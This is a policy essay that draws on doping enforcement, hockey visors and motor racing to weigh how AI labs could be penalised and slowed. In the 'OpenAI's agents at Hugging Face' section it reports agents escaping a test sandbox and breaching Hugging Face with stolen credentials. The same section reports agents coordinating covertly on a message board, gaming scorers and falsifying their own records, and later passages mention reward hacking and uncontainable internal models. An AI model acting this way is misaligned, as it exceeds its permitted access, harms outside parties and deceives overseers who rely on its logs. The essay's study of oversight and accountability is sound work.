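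In athletics, some officials took money to protect athletes from doping cases. Lamine Diack led the world federation from 1999 to 2015. In 2020 a Paris court convicted him of corruption in a scheme that collected about €3.5 million from Russian athletes to delay or hide their cases. It sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and convicted the federation's former head of anti-doping. The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova had paid about €450,000 and ran at the 2012 Olympics. Experts had noticed abnormal blood values in her biological passport, but the people who received the warning took her money to hide it.

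### Russia's shrinking punishment

After WADA's investigator confirmed the Sochi scheme in July 2016, WADA recommended banning Russia's whole team from that summer's Olympics. The International Olympic Committee let each sport's federation decide instead, and about 270 Russians competed. The International Paralympic Committee excluded Russia completely on the same evidence.

In December 2019 WADA punished Russia's agency for the altered laboratory data by ruling that, for four years, Russian athletes could enter the Olympics and world championships only as neutrals. A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut the period to two years and relaxed some conditions. Russian athletes competed at the Tokyo Games as "ROC", for Russian Olympic Committee, in national colours, and won 71 medals.

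The arbitrators said their decision did not excuse the Russian authorities' conduct. They considered whether the penalty was proportionate, and wanted to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport. Many of those athletes had nothing to do with the data, so this is a serious argument. But the government that altered the data lost little more than a flag and an anthem. The deterrence condition requires a penalty that the person making the choice will feel, and sports bodies could reach Russian officials only through their athletes.

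### The 23 Chinese swimmers

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a meet in China. Investigators found traces of the drug in their hotel's kitchen. China's anti-doping agency concluded that the food had been contaminated, and it neither suspended the swimmers nor named them. WADA could have appealed, but it decided that it couldn't disprove the explanation, and outside lawyers advised against an appeal. Some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer.

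The public learned of the case only in April 2024, from The New York Times and the German channel ARD. WADA appointed Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review it. He found no favouritism and thought the decision not to appeal was reasonable, but he found that the Chinese agency had broken procedural rules. WADA took his findings as vindication. Critics, led by the US agency, objected that WADA had chosen its own reviewer and set his questions.

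The contamination explanation may be true, but outsiders find it hard to trust. An agency from the swimmers' own country decided the case in secret, and the body overseeing that agency stayed silent for three years. Publishing the decision in 2021 would have let other experts test the explanation while the evidence was fresh.

The US government then withheld its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million and lost its seat on the executive committee under WADA's rules. Withholding money may be the only real pressure a member government can apply. But if WADA has to worry about losing American money when it clears Chinese athletes, it would also have to worry when it punishes American ones.

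### Separating police from promoters

After the Diack scandal, athletics moved its policing to the Athletics Integrity Unit, which began work in 2017. The unit has its own board and decides whom to test and charge without asking the federation's leaders. It has pursued top athletes, announcing a three-year ban in 2025 for Ruth Chepngetich, who held the women's marathon world record. It also charged senior officials of the Russian athletics federation over documents forged to excuse a high jumper's missed tests. The world federation later fined the Russian federation $10 million.

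The unit still gets most of its money from the world federation, so the separation is incomplete. It has tested more of the top athletes before championships. Nobody has shown that fewer athletes now dope, but a champion has much less reason to expect protection than in Diack's time.

The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) gets much of its money from the US government, yet it banned Lance Armstrong, the most famous American cyclist, after the international cycling federation had protected him. Armstrong sued to stop the agency and lost. So an agency can police its own country's champions if politicians don't control its cases. This is encouraging for AI, although a government has much more at stake in the AI race than in cycling.

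### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems and confined them to an isolated environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found a flaw in the only service connecting this environment to the outside, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

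METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate on a message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to fool the scoring program. Agents also tried to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some false entries. An auditor who relies on a lab's logs may therefore have to consider whether a model has edited them.

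For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove any non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their remit. One commenter on the report's post on the forum LessWrong wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

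The report is detailed and unflattering, so OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing it. But the investigators depended on OpenAI for access and couldn't have imposed a penalty whatever they found. Soon after OpenAI announced the break-in, and weeks before the investigators published their findings, METR asked labs to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

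OpenAI said in August that it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI set the terms itself and could end the slowdown at any time.

### Late notice in Australia

California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state rather than the public.

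Another OpenAI research model had entered a restricted portal for Australian Medicare statistics on 18 June. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay. Officials in Canberra were slow too, judging by the emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

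An 84-day delay is nearly as long as the three-month lead that one American lab may have over the next. If an agreement let labs wait that long, a lab could finish a forbidden project and release the result before anyone began to investigate.

Heavy penalties can give labs a reason to hide incidents. Suppose the penalty for a reported incident is 5, and a lab that stays silent has a one-in-ten chance of exposure. The penalty for a hidden incident must then be above 50 for the expected penalty to be higher for silence than for reporting. In this case, it would make sense to keep the penalty for promptly reported incidents low and make the penalty for concealment more than ten times as high.

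### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

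The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and "self-serving blog posts" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint has some merit, because METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. If the lab that reveals the most is the only one in court, the others will learn to reveal less, although Bonta's case is partly that OpenAI revealed too little.

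The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company. How much that comes to depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| If the court counted | Violations per defendant | Total for both |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each of one million misled users | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

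The number of misled users is invented, but California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement. Only the third total would be more than trivial for a leading lab. Neither side could easily have predicted that total when the tests took place, and a penalty deters best when people know its size beforehand.

The other remedies are closer to those used in sport. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, much as an athlete gives back a medal and prize money. He also wants court orders that would force the company to change its practices. OpenAI didn't profit from its agents' attack, so a court would have to measure whatever time and money a lab saves by testing dangerous models behind weak barriers, which would be hard.

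### What a lab could lose

Penalties for labs may be better measured in time than in money. Suppose a breach puts a lab three months ahead. If it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, a delay must be longer than 30 months to deter it, or longer than 27 on top of losing its three-month lead. A delay that long would probably end its time as a frontier lab. If the chance of getting caught were one in two, a delay of just over six months would be enough, or just over three on top of losing its lead.

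Governments might well be willing to impose three months but not 30, so better verification would also make punishment more believable. The penalties themselves could copy sport's:

| In sport | For an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Cancelled results | No release or internal use of a model trained in breach |
| Deducted points or testing time | A lower computing limit for a fixed period |
| Loss of eligibility | No government contracts or new advanced chips |

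A lab's result is harder to cancel than an athlete's. Even after the lab deletes the forbidden model's weights, its researchers will remember what they learned from the model, and the lab may already have used it to train another. Cutting the lab's computing power would take away some of the remaining advantage. It would also suit a rule about pacing, because it slows down the lab that went too fast. Losing access to chips altogether is so severe that an agreement would have to reserve it for concealment or repeated breaches.

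All of these penalties would also hurt customers and employees who did nothing wrong, as the sanctions on Russia hurt clean athletes. A lab that had already won a lasting lead might be strong enough to ignore them. A penalty imposed within weeks would therefore be worth much more than a larger one years later.

Voluntary promises carry none of these penalties. The Future of Life Institute recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger limits, KQED reports. The White House accord sets no penalties either.

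### Who would decide

The labs shouldn't judge each other, because each would gain from a rival's suspension and might fear the same treatment later. A body that the labs fund and can replace would have the same problems as cycling's federation. A government agency could compel evidence and impose penalties, but the federal government uses American labs' models and wants those labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones. If officials discovered that the leading lab had broken a pacing rule, they would know that a six-month suspension could erase half or more of the American lead.

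That conflict ended very badly in Russia but not at USADA, and the difference seems to lie partly in who controls individual cases. An AI enforcement agency would need a director whom the president couldn't dismiss over a decision, and a budget fixed for several years. The law should also set the range of penalties in advance, so that officials can't quietly reduce one for a favoured company. The agency would have to publish its reasons whenever it found a breach and chose not to punish it. The Chinese swimmers' case suggests the need for this, since WADA's decision not to appeal wasn't public for three years.

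Having more than one enforcer also helps. If two independent agencies each have a 50% chance of acting on a breach, at least one will act 75% of the time. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the penalty needed to offset a gain of 10 then falls from 200 to about 133. American states already play part of this role. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and 15 states jointly demanded explanations (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

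State attorneys general have less reason than the federal government to protect a national lead, but most of them are elected and may want the publicity of suing a famous lab. Fifty attorneys general could also make conflicting demands. A single federal rule would avoid much of that conflict, and letting states enforce it in court if the federal agency didn't act would still leave a second enforcer.

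No court could order the United States or China to suspend its best lab. Each government would have to punish its own labs, and the other would need a right to see the evidence and challenge a decision not to punish. If the challenge failed, the other government could stop complying with the agreement, which is a strong threat but would restart the race if carried out.

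## Checking whether the race has stopped or moved elsewhere

A race could continue even if every lab kept an agreement to the letter. Competitors who feel better protected may take risks they used to avoid. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that Americans drove more dangerously once safety rules had made their cars safer. Competitors may also shift their effort to whatever the rule doesn't restrict. Sport has decades of data on both problems, though sports bodies usually changed several things at once.

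### Shields, visors and helmets

In the 1997–98 season, 11 of 22 Canadian university hockey teams wore full face shields, and the other 11 wore half shields (visors), which leave the lower face open. *The impact of face shield use on concussions in ice hockey* (Benson et al., 2002) followed all 642 players. After a concussion, players with half shields missed an average of 4.07 practices and games, compared with 1.71 for players with full shields.

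If full shields had made players reckless, the players wearing them should have had more concussions or neck injuries. Both groups had these injuries at similar rates, and players with half shields were more than twice as likely to get facial cuts. But one season of data could easily be too little to show a small rise in recklessness. Each team also wore only one kind of shield, so part of the gap in missed games may come from how soon each team's doctors let players return.

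*Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior* (Chong and Restrepo, 2017) did find more aggressive play. Between 2001 and 2006, NHL players could choose whether to wear a visor, while many other leagues they played in during their careers required one. The study compared 268 players who always wore a visor with 565 who wore one only where they had to. It measured risky play by penalty minutes, which players get mostly for fouls such as tripping, hooking and hitting.

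| Average penalty minutes per game | NHL, visors optional | Leagues that required visors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wore a visor | 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Wore one only when required | 0.93 | 1.60 | 0.67 |

Both groups were penalized more outside the NHL, perhaps because referees there were stricter. But the increase was 0.15 minutes per game larger for the reluctant wearers, or 0.19 after the economists adjusted for differences between players, leagues and seasons. The adjusted figure equals about one extra two-minute penalty every ten or eleven games.

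The NHL cancelled its 2004–05 season in a pay dispute, which gave a cleaner test because players had to move to other leagues for reasons unrelated to visors. Among the 236 who went to leagues that required visors, the reluctant wearers earned about 0.44 more penalty minutes per game than expected from the other players' results. The difference disappeared when they returned to the NHL. This result rests on only a few leagues, and it is borderline in the test that accounts for that (p = 0.063). In the full sample, the estimate falls from 0.19 to about 0.15 once the analysis lets players of different ages, positions, sizes and nationalities react differently to the other leagues, and to 0.10 once it does the same for naturally aggressive players.

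So visors probably made some players a little rougher. But penalties aren't injuries, so we can't tell from the study whether visors did more harm than good. The review *Concussion in the National Hockey League* reports no significant difference in concussions between skaters who wore visors and those who didn't, among 787 NHL skaters in 2001–02.

The same review reports that the NHL's concussion rate rose more than tenfold between 1986–87 and 2011–12, when nearly every player wore a helmet. The review suggests that players had become bigger and stronger, and doctors had surely also become quicker to diagnose concussions, so the rise doesn't show that helmets caused it. AI labs that start looking harder for incidents will likewise find more of them, even if their models are getting safer.

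The same caution applies to data on career length, which make the helmet rule look more effective. Players drafted in the ten seasons after the rule had careers about two years longer, on average, than those drafted in the ten seasons before. But about 70% of the league already wore helmets by 1978–79. If the whole gain had come from the other 30%, their careers would have lengthened by nearly seven years on average, which is hard to believe. The league also began drafting younger players at about that time, which would lengthen careers by itself.

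### Racing drivers and the people around them

Motor racing offers better evidence on the Peltzman effect, because officials record every crash and drivers can't avoid the safety rules. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. They estimated that making cars 10% safer leads to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). By a rough calculation, a driver's risk then falls to about 92% of what it was (0.90 × 1.02), so he keeps most of the benefit.

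A safety rule that protects drivers may not protect people outside the car. NASCAR made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that the rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. According to a passage quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. Counting only those injuries would make the rule look like a complete success.

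The offset seems to have been larger in early Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimate can't be very exact, because cars and circuits changed quickly in those years and there were few drivers. Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2023) use data from an online racing simulator in *Unraveling the Peltzman Effect* to argue that drivers' skills and other attributes also matter. An average for the whole field can hide those differences.

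A lab might react to protection as these drivers did. If it installs a good monitoring system for its agents, its managers may let the agents run for longer, with more internet access. Each hour of work would be safer, but the agents would work more hours on harder tasks. When the monitor failed, many of the victims would be outsiders, like the pit crews. This is an inference, and nobody has measured the effect in AI labs. A first step could be to record how much freedom a lab gives its agents before and after it adds a safeguard.

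### Cleaner blood and healthier accounts

Cycling's biological passport seems to have changed riders' blood quickly. According to the federation's figures, the share of samples with an abnormally high or low proportion of new red blood cells fell from about 10% in the years before 2008 to 2% or 3% soon afterwards. EPO disturbs that proportion, so the obvious reading is that riders were using much less of it.

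Riders were probably doping less, but how much less is unclear. Testers began taking many more samples outside races, so the earlier and later samples weren't taken at comparable times. Some riders may also have switched to doses too small to detect. The figures are good evidence that extreme blood doping became rarer, but much weaker evidence of how many riders doped.

European football clubs' finances also improved after UEFA introduced its break-even rule. By UEFA's count, top-division clubs lost about €1.7 billion in 2011 and made a profit of about €600 million in 2017. Television income rose strongly in those years, which would have helped the clubs under any rule, and heavy losses returned when the pandemic emptied stadiums in 2020. The accounts are also doubtful evidence, because a spending rule gives clubs a reason to falsify the numbers used to judge it. If other clubs inflated their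 income as the Premier League's commission found that Manchester City had, some of the reported improvement was not real.

Critics also say that the rule protects the clubs already on top, and UEFA's later 70% limit on squad costs shows how. Under that limit, a club with €800 million of income can spend €560 million on its squad, while a club with €200 million can spend €140 million. A rich owner isn't allowed to close that gap simply by paying for better players.

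League results only partly support the critics. Bayern Munich won eleven German titles in a row from 2013 to 2023, and Juventus won nine Italian ones from 2012 to 2020. But Juventus's run began before clubs faced penalties under the break-even rule, and Italy has had several champions since it ended. Both clubs were also far richer than most of their rivals before the rule, and Champions League prize money kept widening the gap. The rule probably helped preserve their advantage without creating it.

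Formula One's cost cap is the same for every team, so it should narrow the gaps between them. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, the cap's third year, but McLaren won the teams' title in 2024, its first since 1998. Formula One also changed its design rules in 2022, and too few seasons have passed to separate the effect of that change from the cap's.

### If a rule limited only releases

AI labs could respond to a ban on releasing dangerous models by keeping the models for themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside and around the two companies. The sources say both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff have debated whether to stop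 releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some want to stop training new ones.

The sources are unnamed and may include people trying to influence that debate. But Anthropic has since confirmed part of the account. The charts it published in December include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company sells.

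Anyone who judges the speed of AI by what the public can buy is therefore already out of date. A ban on releases would widen the gap between public and internal models. It would reduce some dangers, such as criminals misusing a model, but the lab could still use the model to build its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills also notes that unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in.

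### If a rule limited pretraining

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that would apply before release. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki suggested that labs agree not to go below a certain loss, used alongside other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

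After pretraining, labs improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss doesn't depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) give the figures for some older OpenAI models, scored on a general measure of ability:

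| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. So a limit imposed in 2023 would have barely slowed the company while its models learned to reason. A limit would have more effect now, because pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.3.

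Moving the race into reinforcement learning could make it more dangerous. Models trained this way sometimes learn to get the reward by cheating. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a limit on pretraining led labs to build more environments in a hurry, they would probably introduce more faults.

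Labs could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

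Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A rule against going below 0.60 per token would stop only the second model. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, as long as both models use the same text.

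Researchers would meanwhile keep finding better training methods. If these halved the computing needed for a given result every six months, a lab could do four times as much with the same chips after a one-year limit. It could make up much of the lost time as soon as the limit ended, and a thief or a departing employee could take the methods to a lab that had never agreed to the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to restrict this kind of research too. They still favour Pachocki's limit, because any delay allows more time for safety work, and extending a flawed standard is easier than creating one. That seems right if labs treat the limit as a beginning, but the limit would do more harm than good if governments took it as proof that the problem was solved.

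### If a rule limited computing or required a test

A computing limit has a similar weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world assumed AI would become more capable through bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as giving a model more time to reason. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. A cap at that level would have stopped few of them. A lower cap would catch more, but it would also give companies more reason to find methods that need less computing.

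When a test is required, competitors shift their effort to passing it. When cycling set a safety limit by suspending riders whose blood was more than 50% red cells, some riders used EPO to get as close to 50% as they dared. A lab could similarly train a model on tasks like those in the test until it passed, and learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Evaluators can look for this by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often. If a model passes 95% of the published tests but only 70% of new ones of equal difficulty, the lab has probably trained for the test.

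### Measuring a real slowdown

Because effort can move elsewhere, no single measure can show whether the race has stopped. Kaplan wants labs to track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, 凤凰网科技 reports. Lorica also plans to track how much of the work of developing models is done by AI. It would make sense to add the gap between released and internal models, and the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability.

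The invented figures below show why these measures have to be read together.

| Change over a year | Before the rule | After, if the race slowed | After, if it moved inside the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model's score | +12 | +4 | +4 |
| Best internal model's score | +14 | +5 | +15 |
| Computing needed for a fixed score | −65% | −30% | −70% |
| Share of research tasks AI completes alone | +15 points | +5 points | +20 points |

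Someone who saw only the top row couldn't tell whether the race had stopped or moved elsewhere. Collecting the data for the other rows requires access to the labs, so the embedded evaluators would be the natural people to do it, using tests the labs haven't seen.

Anyone checking whether the race has stopped would need to measure how fast the labs are going before the rule takes effect, so that there is a baseline. They should also compare these labs with others outside the agreement, much as Chong and Restrepo compared two groups of players. If Chinese labs outside the agreement slowed down just as much, the cause might be a shortage of chips. The comparison would be imperfect, because labs outside the agreement copy those inside it and would slow down somewhat when those labs did.

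A slowdown also has to give safety research time to catch up. Evaluators could plant hidden faults in models and record what share the lab's auditors find. If that share stayed at 40% through a year-long pause, the pause would have achieved little, even if the other numbers fell steeply.

### Whether the rules would protect the leading labs

Critics of the labs say safety rules would keep the leaders in front, much as critics of UEFA say about its rules. Whether they are right depends on how the rule works. If one lab has 10 units of computing power, a smaller one has 2, and the rule lets each add 20% a year, they will have about 17.3 and 3.5 after three years. The gap will have grown from 8 units to nearly 14. If the rule instead caps every lab at 10, the smaller one can catch up. The flat cap is fairer, but it could leave more labs level at the frontier, which would give each more reason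 to fear the others.

Fixed costs also favour the leading labs. If audits and tests cost every lab $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. Exempting small labs until their models approach the frontier would remove most of that burden.

The labs' own lobbying doesn't fit neatly with the complaint that safety laws simply protect the leaders. If they did, the leaders should welcome them. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports criticism of a political fund for campaigning against the author of New York's AI safety law. The fund's biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But a company may oppose a state law and still want a federal one that suits it better.

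A rule that limited only releases would probably entrench the leaders most. The labs with the strongest models would still use them for research and perhaps sell the resulting products, while customers and smaller rivals couldn't get the models. According to Mills, some people already see this arrangement as a solution. Regulators could check for entrenchment by tracking how many months the fifth-best lab is behind the first, with internal models included, and whether any new company reaches the frontier after the rule begins.
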